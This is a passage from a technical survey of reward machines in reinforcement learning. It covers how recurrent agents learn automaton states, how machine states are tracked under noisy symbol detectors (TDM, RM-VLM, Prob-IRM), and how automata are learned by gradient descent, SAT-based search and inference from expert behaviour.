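With A2C, the network earned no more reward than random play and learned almost nothing about the state. PPO did better on both tasks. On parity, the 95 percent interval for its score (±0.14) includes the score of random play, so the gain in reward is uncertain. The gain in the probe gap is clearer, at 0.13 ± 0.09.

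Allchin then gave A2C five times as much training, with ten seeds. On divisibility by 3, its score rose to 0.95 and its probe gap to +0.34, so it had failed earlier because it had too little training. On parity, its score stayed at 0.67 and its probe gap at +0.02.

### Which automata are hard to learn from reward

Parity is a permutation automaton, in which no symbol sends two states to the same next state. A 1 swaps "even" and "odd", and a 0 leaves both as they are. The agent can never safely forget an earlier symbol, because every one still affects the current state.

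Allchin suggests a possible reason why agents learn such states poorly from reward. In parity, a single random symbol later in the episode makes "even" and "odd" equally likely again. If the agent has not yet learned to react to later symbols, an early action then has no effect on the expected reward, so the agent gets no signal about it. The signal survives only when the agent controls every remaining step, and with ten steps left the chance of that is 0.5¹⁰, about one in a thousand. A policy that reacts to later symbols can avoid this problem.

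To see how general the problem is, he generated 153 random automata with three to seven states and trained a GRU on each with PPO, using five seeds. An automaton failed the probe if the classifier achieved, on average, less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state.

| Type of automaton | Failed the probe | State learned, poor score | Solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
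| Permutation | 86 | 8 | 9 | 103 |
| Other | 20 | 13 | 17 | 50 |

The pattern held when Allchin used a more flexible probe, and when he set the pass mark anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. High scores without the state were rare, as only two of the 106 automata that failed the probe scored 0.85 or more.

### What this means for the LSTM baseline

Allchin's results cast doubt on using A2C to judge what recurrent networks can do. An LSTM trained with PPO might have come closer to the NRM's performance.

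The type of task also supports this. None of the eight tasks from 2024 is a permutation automaton. In "a then b", for instance, reading a leads to "waiting for b" from both of the first two states. Allchin also hand-wrote several similar tasks, such as a workflow in which the agent has to authenticate, fetch and submit. PPO solved them with a reward only at the end and without being given the automaton. The networks had some advantages over the 2024 LSTM, since they received the correct symbols and trained on about 384,000 episodes instead of 10,000. With only 10,000 episodes, the NRM could still do much better than a recurrent network.

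The choice of recurrent network also matters, so one LSTM is a poor stand-in for recurrent agents in general. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained five networks with memory and one without, using PPO and ten seeds. In one task, the agent has to find an invisible path by trial and error and returns to the start after each wrong step. All five networks with memory succeeded in only 14 to 20 percent of episodes. Adding an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching something new in the current episode, raised two newer designs to 56 and 63 percent, but the LSTM only to 17 percent. When the task was to repeat a list of symbols in reverse, the LSTM and the GRU did well while several newer designs failed.

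The results of Malegaonkar and colleagues suggest another reason for the LSTM's trouble with forbidden items. When they added a small penalty for stepping off the path, every network's success rate fell to zero because the agents stopped exploring, although the best policy had not changed. With an exploration bonus, the networks with memory recovered. The 2024 LSTM may likewise have learned to avoid lava and then stopped looking for the other items. The NRM and the reward machine did better with the same penalties and A2C settings, so the machine state may help an agent explore as well as remember.

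### When supplying the state should help most

Allchin's study supports giving the agent the machine state, particularly for tasks that involve counting, such as "visit the door an even number of times". The networks rarely learned the states needed for such tasks from reward alone, but an automaton can supply them from the first step if the symbols are correct. The 2024 tasks involve no such counting, so their results probably understate what the machine state could add over a well-trained recurrent network.

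Two of Allchin's experiments come close to testing a policy that receives the exact state as input. In the first, he trained the network to predict the true state as well as to earn reward. This made almost no difference for divisibility by 2 or 3, but it raised the score for divisibility by 11 from 0.46 to about 0.89.

In the other experiment, he added an extra symbol to each observation. With probability 0.1 it identified the true state, and otherwise it was random. On divisibility by 5, this raised the score from about 0.50 to 0.90, although the agent could not tell which symbols were random. Even a very unreliable hint about the state can therefore help a lot, which is encouraging for an NRM whose grounder is still learning. But the noise in this experiment was drawn anew at every step, while a grounder that misclassifies a cell will make the same error on every visit.

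Knowing the state does not guarantee a good policy. On a task where the string had to end in 1000, the probe gap was +0.62, but the score was only 0.41. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco found that with sparse rewards, even an agent with the exact machine state may learn only to avoid the forbidden items.

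## Tracking the machine state when a given symbol detector makes mistakes

An NRM learns its symbols from rewards, but sometimes a designer already has a detector for them, such as a robot's sensor, a classifier trained on labelled pictures, or a vision-language model that answers questions about images. These detectors all make mistakes, and because the automaton has a memory, one false detection of a pickaxe can leave it in the wrong state for the rest of an episode. The task is then to estimate the machine state from unreliable labels.

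### Why the machine state is hidden

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) shows that acting with an error-prone symbol detector is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent's observations depend on the current state but need not reveal it. The hidden state is the pair (s, q) of environment state and machine state. The true labels determine how the machine state changes, but the agent sees only its observations and the detector's output. It receives the true rewards only during training, so the trained agent can't use them to infer its progress through the task either.

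They also prove that the choice of detector never changes the best possible behaviour, and that a good detector only makes this behaviour easier to learn. The detector computes its output from the agent's past observations and actions, so an agent that remembered all of these could compute the same output itself.

Seeing the true labels can allow better behaviour only if the observations hide part of the environment. Suppose the environment stays in one of two identical-looking states for the whole episode, and the agent earns a reward for choosing the action that matches the state. The agent can only guess unless it sees a label that holds in just one of the states, in which case it can identify the state after the first step.

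### Trusting labels and averaging over them

The simplest tracker treats the most likely label at each step as correct and looks up the next state in the transition table, so it can't represent uncertainty.

Li and colleagues call the second tracker independent belief updating. It weights every transition by the probability of its label, as the NRM update does, and returns a distribution over machine states. It fails when errors repeat, although it appears to fix the first tracker's overconfidence.

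Suppose the agent stands still in front of a rock, and the detector gives "pickaxe" a 10 percent probability. At each step, a tenth of the probability in "waiting for a" moves to "waiting for b", and nothing moves it back. After ten identical pictures, the tracker puts the probability that the agent has reached the pickaxe at 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent. But the object is a pickaxe in all ten pictures or in none, so the probability should still be 10 percent. During NRM training, rewards that contradicted the 65 percent estimate would lower the detector's 10 percent, but a fixed detector isn't corrected this way.

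The second weakness is that the update can't use later observations to correct earlier probabilities. In a proof by Li and colleagues, a fair coin flip decides a hidden fact at the start of the episode, and the automaton leaves its first state if the coin shows heads. The first observation reveals nothing, so the tracker correctly gives each machine state a probability of 50 percent. The second observation reveals tails, so the automaton never left its first state. But no transition leads back to that state, so the tracker keeps at least 50 percent on the wrong state, whatever the detector outputs.

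### Predicting the state from the whole history

The third tracker, temporal dependency modelling (TDM), avoids both problems by skipping the step-by-step update. Instead, a recurrent network predicts the state distribution directly from the history. Because it trains on the true machine states, it can learn to treat ten views of one rock as a single piece of evidence, and to use a late observation to resolve earlier uncertainty.

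A simpler fix is to update the distribution only on the first visit to each cell. Earlier work did this in small grids, but it doesn't work in continuous environments, where the agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice and the detector can make the same error in similar states.

Li and colleagues compared the trackers in four environments. In the gold mine, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. In the traffic-light environment, the agent drives to a package and back with only a forward-facing camera, and the penalty for running a red light comes when it gets home. In the kitchen environment, it has to make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house, and it can't see from the foyer which of them already are. The trackers led to these behaviours:

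| Environment | Trusting each label | Independent update | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mine | Digs at a pyrite cell that it rates 60 percent likely to be gold, then leaves for the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several different cells |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the crossing, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Wanders around outside the kitchen | Enters and does the chores |

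An agent that reverses through the crossing can't see the light. The probability that the light is red is usually below half, so the tracker that treats labels as correct never records a violation.

In the kitchen, each chore is already done at the start with probability 1/3. The independent update treats every step in the foyer as a new chance that the chore is done. After ten steps, it gives a 98 percent probability that any one chore is done and about 95 percent that all three are, when the correct probability for all three is 1/27, or about 4 percent. Trusting labels works here only because the tracker rounds each 1/3 down to "not done", so the agent goes in to look.

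In the fourth environment, a robot car has to touch a pillar of a named colour and then enter a portal. All three trackers led to effective policies, although only TDM estimated the machine state accurately on random routes. The detector's output was uncertain mainly when the car was just about close enough to count as touching a pillar, and the agent learned to drive closer. An agent can therefore sometimes compensate for a poor tracker by avoiding situations where the detector is uncertain.

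TDM performed nearly as well as an agent with the true labels in all four environments, while agents with a memory but no automaton made little progress. But TDM needs the most supervision. Li and colleagues built the detectors for the gold mine by hand. In the other three environments, they trained each network on 2,000 episodes with true labels and machine states, which came to between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps. They kept training the networks on true labels while the policy learned in the traffic-light and kitchen environments. A TDM network also works for only one automaton and may learn rare transitions badly.

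The other two trackers can reuse one detector for every task with the same symbols, and that detector may need no special training. In the traffic-light environment, the vision-language model GPT-4o estimated the machine state almost as well as a detector trained on true labels.

### RM-VLM

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) tracks the machine state using knowledge about the environment and an estimate of how often the detector errs, which requires only a small set of true labels. A language model writes the reward machine from a task description in English, and a vision-language model labels the images. The open model Gemma-4-31B serves as both.

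The test of the writing step covered 12 tasks in three environments, with ten runs per task. The model first generated one set of propositions for all the tasks in an environment, then wrote a machine for each task. In 114 of the 120 runs, the machine was equivalent to an expert's, judged by comparing the shortest label sequences that complete the task, up to length 15. The other six machines were malformed, for instance because two transitions applied at once.

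The model received the expert's propositions and wrote one small machine per independent sub-task, and a program combined them. All 120 of the resulting machines were correct. When the model had to write the whole machine at once, 87 of 120 were correct, and it failed every time on the three robot tasks that allow sub-tasks in different orders.

However, experts wrote the propositions, machines and priors used in the policy experiments. The experiments therefore test the tracking and the image labels, but not the full path from an English sentence to a trained robot.

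**The update.** Let y be the set of propositions that the detector reports, and x the set that is really true. For each pair of machine states q and q′, the system computes

C(q, q′, y) = Σₓ P(x | q) · P(y | x),

where the sum covers every x that takes the automaton from q to q′. The prior P(x | q) is the probability of x when the machine is in state q. The second factor comes from the detector's error rates, which are how often it reports each proposition when it is true and when it is false. The new probability of q′ is proportional to Σ_q P(q) · C(q, q′, y), where P(q) is the old probability of q, and the system rescales the results to add up to 1.

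The rescaling lowers the probability of machine states in which a report would be unlikely, so later reports can undo an earlier mistake.

The prior helps by ruling out impossible combinations. In one example, the agent must reach a red object in a grid where every object has both a colour and a shape. The detector reports 90 percent of true propositions and 5 percent of false ones. If it reports "red" but no shape, the machine stays in its initial state with 94 percent probability, because the report is probably a false alarm. If it reports "red" and "circle", the probability of success rises to 84 percent.

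The machines also include physical preconditions that the task description leaves out. For example, a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, so a false "drawer open" detection can't complete the task while the drawer is locked.

The update still treats errors at different steps as independent, so it handles scattered errors much better than persistent ones. Suppose a closed drawer opens with a probability of 0.005 per step and then stays open, and the detector reports "open" for 90 percent of open drawers and 10 percent of closed ones. One false report raises the probability of "open" to only 4 percent, and if the next report is "closed", it falls below 1 percent. But if the closed drawer looks open from the camera's position, the detector repeats the false report, and the probability rises to 31, 81 and 97 percent over the next three steps.

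Li and colleagues trained their policies on true rewards. RM-VLM has no true rewards, so it calculates rewards from its distribution over machine states, and errors in tracking the state cause errors in the reward. With the independent update, an agent could earn reward for standing in front of the rock.

For each machine state, the system keeps the expected total reward so far, assuming the machine is in that state. It averages these totals, weighted by each state's probability, and rewards the agent with the change in the average. In a task that gives +1 on completion, this is the change in the probability of "done". If that probability rises from 0 to 0.6 and then falls to 0.1, the agent receives +0.6 and then −0.5. The agent can't collect the same reward repeatedly by making the estimate go up and down. When the machine state is certain, this reward equals the ordinary reward. The system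 also adds potential-based shaping for progress through the machine.

**Robot manipulation.** The hardest images came from a simulated robot arm with a drawer, a window, a cube and two lock buttons. The policies learned offline from a fixed record of a million steps. Parac, Ardon and colleagues compared three trackers with the same system given true labels. The table shows success rates averaged over five seeds.

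| Task | Trusting labels | Independent update | Full update | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and lock them | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put cube in drawer and open window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The full update matched true labels on three of the four tasks, even though some image labels were very poor. The model judged correctly whether the cube was in the drawer in 99 percent of frames, but whether the window was fully open in only 59 percent, which is worse than the 64 percent it would have scored by always answering "no". Its precision and recall imply that it reported an open window in 40 percent of frames when the window was open and in about 30 percent when it was not. Many weak readings can add up to a usable estimate, and the reliable labels for the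 locks presumably helped.

The task "Close both and lock them" depends most on the unreliable labels, since the system has to recognise a closed drawer and a closed window. But the labels alone don't explain its low success rate of 0.53, because the rate rose to 0.92 when Parac, Ardon and colleagues used a different offline learning algorithm with the same kind of rewards. That algorithm did worse on the two cube tasks.

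The table also overstates what the update alone contributes. On the robot tasks, the two simpler trackers used machines without extra states for preconditions such as unlocking, so the gain comes from the update, the prior and these extra states together.

A second experiment gave all three trackers the same machine. The agent had to visit six objects in a grid, following rules about the order, and the researchers flipped each true label with a fixed probability.

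| Flip probability | Trusting labels | Independent update | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

A flip rate of only 2 percent put the tracker that trusts labels in the wrong state in 46 percent of episodes. The full update was the most robust to flips, and it tolerated some error in its assumed flip rate. When the true rate was 2 percent, assuming half or twice that rate changed success by at most 0.02, but when it was 5 percent, assuming twice the true rate reduced success to zero. Each flip was independent of the others, as the update assumes, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles persistent errors.

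Parac, Ardon and colleagues also compared RM-VLM with two methods that use the vision-language model directly to judge either progress or success on the whole task. RM-VLM did better on all 12 tasks. When the agent had to visit three triangles in order, it succeeded every time with RM-VLM and 31 percent of the time with the better of the two direct methods. These results support asking the model about one proposition at a time and using an automaton as the memory, although RM-VLM also had the advantage of a reward machine supplied by an expert.

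### Learning the machine from noisy labels

Prob-IRM learns a reward machine from noisy labels while the agent trains, so it doesn't need to be given one. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for small grids, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extended it to continuous environments.

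The method starts from a noisy labelling function, which gives each proposition a probability at every step. In the experiments, each proposition has a sensor that either fires or does not, and Bayes' rule converts its output into a probability. Even a good sensor can leave a rare event uncertain. In an office grid with coffee at 2 of 108 cells, an alarm from a coffee sensor that is right 99 percent of the time means coffee with a probability of only 65 percent, because many of the alarms occur at the other 106 cells.

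Prob-IRM runs its machine with the independent update. If the agent stays in that cell and the sensor fires three steps in a row, the probability that it has found coffee rises from 65 to 88 to 96 percent. The 2026 paper lists this as a limitation, since the detections may all come from the same error. In that case, the probability should stay at 65 percent.

The independent update would also be wrong if the sensor's errors were independent from one reading to the next. Two alarms in the same cell should then give a probability of 99.5 percent. An alarm followed by silence should bring the probability back to about 2 percent, but the update would leave it at 65 percent. It treats each reading as a separate chance that the event happened, when both readings are evidence about the same cell.

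Earlier methods for clean labels look for a small machine that fits every recorded episode. With noisy labels, such a machine would also fit the sensor errors. Prob-IRM instead draws ten possible label sequences from each noisy episode, including each proposition with its estimated probability. The logic-based learning system ILASP then looks for the machine with the lowest total penalty, which increases with the machine's size and with every sequence it gets wrong. The penalty for getting a sequence wrong is higher if that sequence appears often among the samples, so ILASP can ignore an unusual one if fitting it would need a more complicated machine.

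The method assumes the agent knows for certain whether each episode ended in success, failure or neither. After each episode, the method compares this outcome with the machine's final state distribution. If the two disagree too much on average, ILASP searches for a new machine. The agent then has to relearn its policy from scratch, because the machine states the policy relied on no longer exist.

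Because rare sequences have little weight, ILASP could discard a correct but unusual route to success. The 2026 version reduces this risk by adding examples generated from the previous machine, and it keeps that machine unless the new one scores better. In theory the method could still alternate between two machines forever, but each switch would need exponentially more episodes than the one before.

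Parać and colleagues tested three tasks in the office grid: fetching coffee, fetching coffee and mail, and visiting four places in order. When only the sensors for the first required items were noisy, agents with learned machines often matched agents with handwritten ones in a similar number of episodes. The agents with learned machines did worse on the four-place task when a positive reading was correct with a probability of 0.8 or 0.5, and on the coffee-and-mail task at 0.5. When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, the method worked reliably down to a probability of about 0.75. At 0.5 it did not finish within 24 hours.

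Parac and colleagues replaced the table of action values with a neural network trained by PPO and added an environment where the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. They tested probabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Prob-IRM solved all six tasks at all three, except that its average on the four-place task fell at 0.8 because of one difficult set of maps. It was usually slower than using a handwritten machine, because it had to learn its own first.

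An older method that treats every label as correct did well on most tasks without noise but much worse when noise was added. A recurrent PPO agent failed on all the office tasks. It solved the two easier ball tasks more slowly than Prob-IRM and made no progress on the hardest one.

Longer tasks are a more serious problem. When the probability was 0.8, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did somewhat worse with four and much worse with five. If each required detection is kept in sampling with probability 0.8, a sampled sequence keeps all three with probability 0.51 but all five with only 0.33. False alarms elsewhere in the episode further reduce the number of clean examples. ILASP's search for a machine also took a larger share of the running time, rising from under 1 percent on the coffee tasks to an average of 27 percent, and up to 75 percent, on the four-place task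 at 0.8.

Parac and colleagues report that repeated readings had little effect in practice. Their simulated sensors may explain this. When a coffee sensor of the kind described above detects nothing, the probability that the agent is at the coffee is about 0.0002, which adds up to only about 9 percent over a 500-step episode.

Two other experiments suggest that detector mistakes can matter. When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the correct handwritten one. The handwritten machine accumulated small false probabilities of success until the episode ended too early, while the learned machine accumulated them more slowly.

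The second experiment used linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes in place of the simulated sensors. Both the learned and the handwritten machine led to suboptimal policies, and the learned machine's policy was slightly worse. Unlike the simulated sensors, a classifier repeats its errors on identical inputs, as a trained symbol grounder does.

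## Learning the automaton itself from rewards

Prob-IRM finds its automaton by a logical search over sensor labels, whereas an NRM can learn its automaton by gradient descent, with the same reward-prediction loss that trains the symbol grounder. Learning the automaton helps when nobody knows in advance exactly what the environment rewards. But the task is often known, and a task such as "a then b" carries over to a new environment even if its symbols look different there. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco give this as their reason for fixing the automaton and learning only the grounder in their 2026 paper, although their model can learn both.

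### Transition tables as trainable parameters

A gradient step can't adjust a transition matrix directly, because its rows might stop adding up to 1 or contain negative numbers. The learnable version stores an unrestricted number θ for each entry and computes every row with a softmax. The probability of moving from machine state k to l on symbol i is

Mᵢ[k, l] = exp(θᵢ[k, l] / τ) / Σₘ exp(θᵢ[k, m] / τ),

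where τ is the temperature. The reward matrix works the same way, with one column for each reward value the agent has encountered.

Suppose one row of a three-state machine has the parameters 0.2, 1.0 and 0.5. The temperature determines how close the row is to a single choice:

| Temperature | To state 0 | To state 1 | To state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.219 | 0.486 | 0.295 |
| 0.5 | 0.129 | 0.637 | 0.234 |
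| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

A low temperature makes the machine almost deterministic but also hard to correct. An entry with probability p changes with its own parameter at a rate of p(1 − p)/τ. For the move to state 0, that rate is 0.17 at temperature 1 and only 0.003 at temperature 0.1. If state 0 were the right destination, training at the lower temperature would take a long time to correct the row.

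The backward pass already provides what the matrices need. With g(t) as the gradient of the loss at the state distribution, the gradient for the entry Mᵢ[k, l] is

Σₜ q(t−1)[k] · pᵢ(t) · g(t)[l].

A transition therefore receives a gradient only from steps where the machine assigns nonzero probability both to being in state k and to reading symbol i. Gradients also shrink more than with a given automaton, because untrained transition matrices mix the states almost completely.

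### Reading off and minimising the automaton

Keeping only the largest entry in each row and each reward gives a definite automaton. This is the same as evaluating the softmax at a temperature near zero.

The definite automaton extracted from the soft one can behave differently. If a row keeps the machine in its current state with probability 0.95, the soft machine has only a 21 percent chance of still being there after 30 steps, while the definite automaton stays there forever. The difference disappears only if the rows are already close to one-hot when training ends.

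The learned automaton usually has more states than it needs, so a minimisation algorithm merges the duplicates. Suppose a five-state machine has learned "a then b", but state 3 is a copy of state 0 and no sequence reaches state 4. The algorithm drops state 4 and groups the others by reward, which gives {0, 1, 3} and {2}. Symbol b sends state 1 to state 2 but keeps states 0 and 3 within {0, 1, 3}, so the algorithm splits off state 1. No symbol distinguishes 0 from 3, so they merge, leaving three states.

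### DeepDFA

Umili and Capobianco tested this approach on a simpler problem, with no grounder and no agent. DeepDFA learns from strings of known symbols, where each string has a label for whether a hidden automaton accepts it. For each symbol in a string, DeepDFA multiplies the state distribution by that symbol's trainable matrix. It then outputs the probability that the final state is accepting and compares this with the label using cross-entropy.

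The temperature starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 percent per epoch for at most 200 epochs, so it never drops below about 0.82. Umili and Capobianco observe that the soft and definite automata already reach the same accuracy at a temperature of around 0.8. The rows must therefore become nearly one-hot mainly because training drives the parameters apart, and the cooling contributes little.

The targets were the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark with two symbols and two to five states, and random automata generated with 10, 20 or 30 states. Test strings were three times as long as the longest training strings. There were three baselines:

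- **DFA-Inductor** looks for the smallest automaton that fits every training string. It uses a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once.
- **L\* extraction** trains an ordinary recurrent network and then queries it to build an automaton that behaves the same way.
- **DFA-Generator** is an earlier neural network with the structure of an automaton.

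On the Tomita languages, DeepDFA and DFA-Inductor both reached 100 percent accuracy with the right number of states. L\* extraction did so on six of the seven, but for Tomita 6 it produced automata with an average of 171 states instead of 3. The test sets for five of the languages had only 20 strings each, so the correct state counts are better evidence than the accuracy. Tomita 5 and 6 are permutation automata, the type that Allchin's agents rarely learned from reward. DeepDFA's task was easier because it learned these two languages from about 2,000 and 3,400 labelled strings, which did not depend on its own choices.

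Umili and Capobianco then flipped 1 percent of the training labels. DFA-Inductor has to fit the wrong labels too, and it ran out of memory on five of the seven languages. On the other two, it found automata with 12 and 10 states where 2 and 3 are enough. DeepDFA still recovered all seven. On Tomita 5, it tolerated up to 15 percent wrong labels.

Larger automata were harder to recover from noisy labels. The table gives DeepDFA's test accuracy and its average number of states after minimisation.

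| States generated | Symbols | Clean labels | States found | 1% wrong labels | States found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 100% | 8.0 | 93.6% | 11.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 100% | 10.6 | 95.1% | 37.2 |
| 20 | 2 | 100% | 14.0 | 99.6% | 14.7 |
| 20 | 3 | 99.9% | 18.7 | 96.0% | 34.9 |
| 30 | 2 | 100% | 22.6 | 99.6% | 22.6 |
| 30 | 3 | 100% | 28.0 | 98.7% | 55.1 |

With clean labels, DFA-Inductor was equally accurate up to 20 states and ran out of memory at 30. With noisy labels, it failed on all the random automata. DFA-Generator usually ran out of time. L\* extraction did well with two symbols but fell to about 60 percent accuracy on the largest three-symbol automata.

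DeepDFA's accuracy seems to drop only modestly with noisy labels, though the comparison is inexact because the clean results average the best five of ten runs and the noisy ones average all ten. A bigger problem is that, with three symbols, a few wrong labels made the automata roughly two to three and a half times as large. An automaton with 55 states and three symbols has 165 transitions, which is a lot for a person to check.

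DeepDFA also needs a state limit well above the size of the target automaton. For one random automaton generated with 20 states, it did best when the limit was at least 70. Raising the limit as high as 120 did no harm, because minimisation removed most of the surplus states.

### Learning the grounder and the automaton together

Dewidar and Umili combined trainable matrices with a trainable grounder, so their fully learnable NRM must learn both the symbols and the task. They otherwise kept the 2024 setup, with the same eight formulas, the coordinate and image versions of the grid world, A2C, and five seeds per task. The machine had 5 symbols and either 5 or 30 states, which gives 125 or 4,500 transition parameters.

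The temperature was fixed at 0.5 for both the grounder and the matrices. This doesn't force the machine to be deterministic, because dividing every parameter by 0.5 only doubles it, and training can still produce soft rows by keeping the parameters close together.

The learnable NRM generally earned more reward during training than the LSTM, which was again the baseline. Its lead was clearest on the four tasks with forbidden items. Dewidar and Umili attribute this to the immediate, unambiguous penalties for touching those items.

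That explains why the NRM learns quickly on these tasks, but the LSTM received the same penalties. As in the 2024 comparison, only the NRM also trained on recorded episodes to predict rewards, which may explain part of the gap. This comparison is fairer than the 2024 one in one respect, because neither method receives the formula. The only extra information the NRM has about the task is the number of symbols.

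Surprisingly, the number of states made little difference to the rewards. "Visit a, b and c" needs eight machine states, and "a then b, and c at any time" needs six. No deterministic machine with five states can predict the rewards correctly after every history in these tasks, whatever symbols its grounder uses. A soft machine can do somewhat better, because a distribution over five states can represent more than five situations. The policy may also do well with an incomplete record of the past. Good rewards are therefore not evidence that the machine has learned the right automaton.

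### How explainable the learned machine is

Dewidar and Umili present explainability as a main advantage over recurrent networks, since an automaton is finite and compact, but their experiments don't test this. They report only training-reward curves, and don't extract an automaton from a trained machine or compare it with the true one. Because the temperature is fixed at 0.5, it is also unclear whether a definite automaton would behave like the soft machine that the policy used.

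The machine also received the true number of symbols, which Dewidar and Umili acknowledge is unrealistic in many settings. With too few symbols, the grounder would have to merge items with different roles in the task, while extra symbols could lead it to split one item into several, for instance by giving each empty cell on one side of the grid its own symbol.

Even a perfect learner could identify the symbols and states only up to renaming. If the grounder swaps its outputs for symbols 1 and 2, and the machine also swaps the matrices M₁ and M₂, every predicted reward stays the same. Likewise, if Π is a matrix that reorders the states without moving the initial one, replacing each Mᵢ with ΠᵀMᵢΠ and the reward matrix Mᵣ with ΠᵀMᵣ changes no prediction. With five symbols and five states, there are 5! × 4! = 2,880 ways to reorder the same machine.

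Renaming states is harmless, because their meaning comes from the transitions and rewards, but renaming symbols matters more. The rewards identify a and b when the designer supplies the automaton for "a then b", but if the machine learns the automaton too, nothing connects any of its symbols to the word "pickaxe". The learned rule might be "symbol 4, then symbol 2", and a person would have to look at the pictures the grounder assigns to each symbol to understand it. With five symbols this wouldn't take long, provided each symbol corresponds to one kind of item.

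The grounder could also merge the three kinds of item that "a then b" ignores, as it can when the automaton is given. Its symbols would then not transfer to a task that forbids lava.

### Searching for the smallest machine

Other researchers learn reward machines by search, and several of them do compare the result with the true machine. The oldest method here comes from Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. Krug and Neider extend it to raw state variables. Two further methods infer the machine from an agent's behaviour without seeing any rewards. They appear in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) and *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026). The methods need different inputs:

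| Method | Must be given | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Dewidar and Umili | Observations, rewards, number of symbols | None |
| Xu and colleagues | Correct labels, rewards | Optimal policy in the limit, if episodes are long enough and each machine is the smallest that fits |
| Krug and Neider | Numerical state variables, rewards, conditions or templates for them | Equivalent machine in the limit, if the templates can express the true conditions; optimal policy if the state space is finite |
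| Shehab and colleagues (2025) | Correct labels, a model of the environment, an optimal agent's policy, a limit on machine states | A machine that leads to the same optimal policy |
| Shehab and colleagues (2026) | The same, without labels | A machine and labelling that fit the policy for histories of any length |

Parac and colleagues' Prob-IRM belongs with these methods too, but it is built for noisy labels.

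Xu and colleagues start with a guess at the reward machine and train a policy with it. Whenever the environment gives a reward that the guess does not predict, they store the episode as a counterexample. A solver then looks for the smallest machine that fits all the counterexamples, trying machines with one state, then two, and so on.

Suppose the task is "a then b" with a reward only on completion, and the first counterexample is the sequence a, b with rewards 0 and 1. The smallest machine that fits has a single state and gives a reward of 1 for every b. The agent then goes straight to b and receives 0, which produces a second counterexample that no one-state machine can fit along with the first. A two-state machine could still be wrong, for example by treating any first visit as progress, but then the sequence b, b would expose the error.

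Finding the smallest machine is NP-complete, so the time it takes can grow very quickly with the number of counterexamples and states. Xu and colleagues therefore used a faster method in their experiments. It builds a tree with a branch for every recorded sequence, then merges states as long as the result still fits the data. This method takes polynomial time, but the machine may not be the smallest, and the guarantee of an optimal policy no longer applies.

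The method still worked well. In one task, a car had to drive to a destination and follow the right-of-way rules at junctions, with a reward only at the end. The method found an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while the reward for two baselines without a reward machine stayed near zero for two million steps. The learned machine looked different from the true one but gave the same rewards for every label sequence that could occur on that map. On another map, other sequences might occur, and the two machines could give different rewards.

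When a search produces a new machine, the agent may lose what it learned with the old one. Xu and colleagues keep some of it by comparing the two machines. If a state in the new machine gives the same rewards as a state in the old one for every future label sequence, the agent copies the old state's action values. Xu and colleagues prove that the optimal values of such states are equal. Gradient descent changes the machine more gradually, so it doesn't need this step, though the meaning of the machine's states can still shift.

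### Conditions on raw state variables

Krug and Neider's method learns both the automaton's transitions and the conditions on them. A designer can supply a list of possible conditions or only a template, such as a box with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. Given a template, the solver sets the limits, for example 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6 for one room.

If two boxes overlapped, it would be unclear which transition the machine should take. Checking every possible point for overlaps would greatly slow the solver. Krug and Neider avoid the check by defining each condition as "inside this box and outside all the others", so no two conditions can hold at once.

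The test environment was an office grid where the agent earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for visiting three places in order. In the discrete version, the learned machines were equivalent to the true one for every episode that could occur. When the designer supplied the conditions, the learned machine had one state fewer than the true one, because episodes end at the last reward and it needs no separate "done" state.

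In the continuous version, the machine learned from templates was not quite equivalent to the true one. Some of its limits were wrong by up to about 0.002, so it gave the wrong reward in thin strips along the edges of a room. More counterexamples would narrow the strips further. The policies were good but not optimal, as expected, since deep Q-networks have no convergence guarantee.

This is much stronger evidence than reward curves that the result is readable, but the method suits observations made up of a few meaningful variables rather than images.

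### Inferring the machine from behaviour

The two methods that have no access to rewards learn the machine from an expert's actions. If the expert chooses differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. In the corridor, an expert in the middle cell goes left before it has the pickaxe and right afterwards, so the machine needs at least two states. Each such pair of histories becomes a constraint for a SAT solver. The 2025 method then finds rewards that make the expert's policy optimal.

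Histories can be arbitrarily long, but Shehab and colleagues prove that a limited length is enough. If the true machine and the learned one run side by side in an environment with |S| states, and each machine has at most u states, there are at most |S| · u² combinations of environment and machine states. A history with more steps than that must repeat a combination, and cutting out the steps between the repeats leaves both machines in the same final states. Any disagreement between the machines therefore shows up in a history of at most |S| · u² steps.

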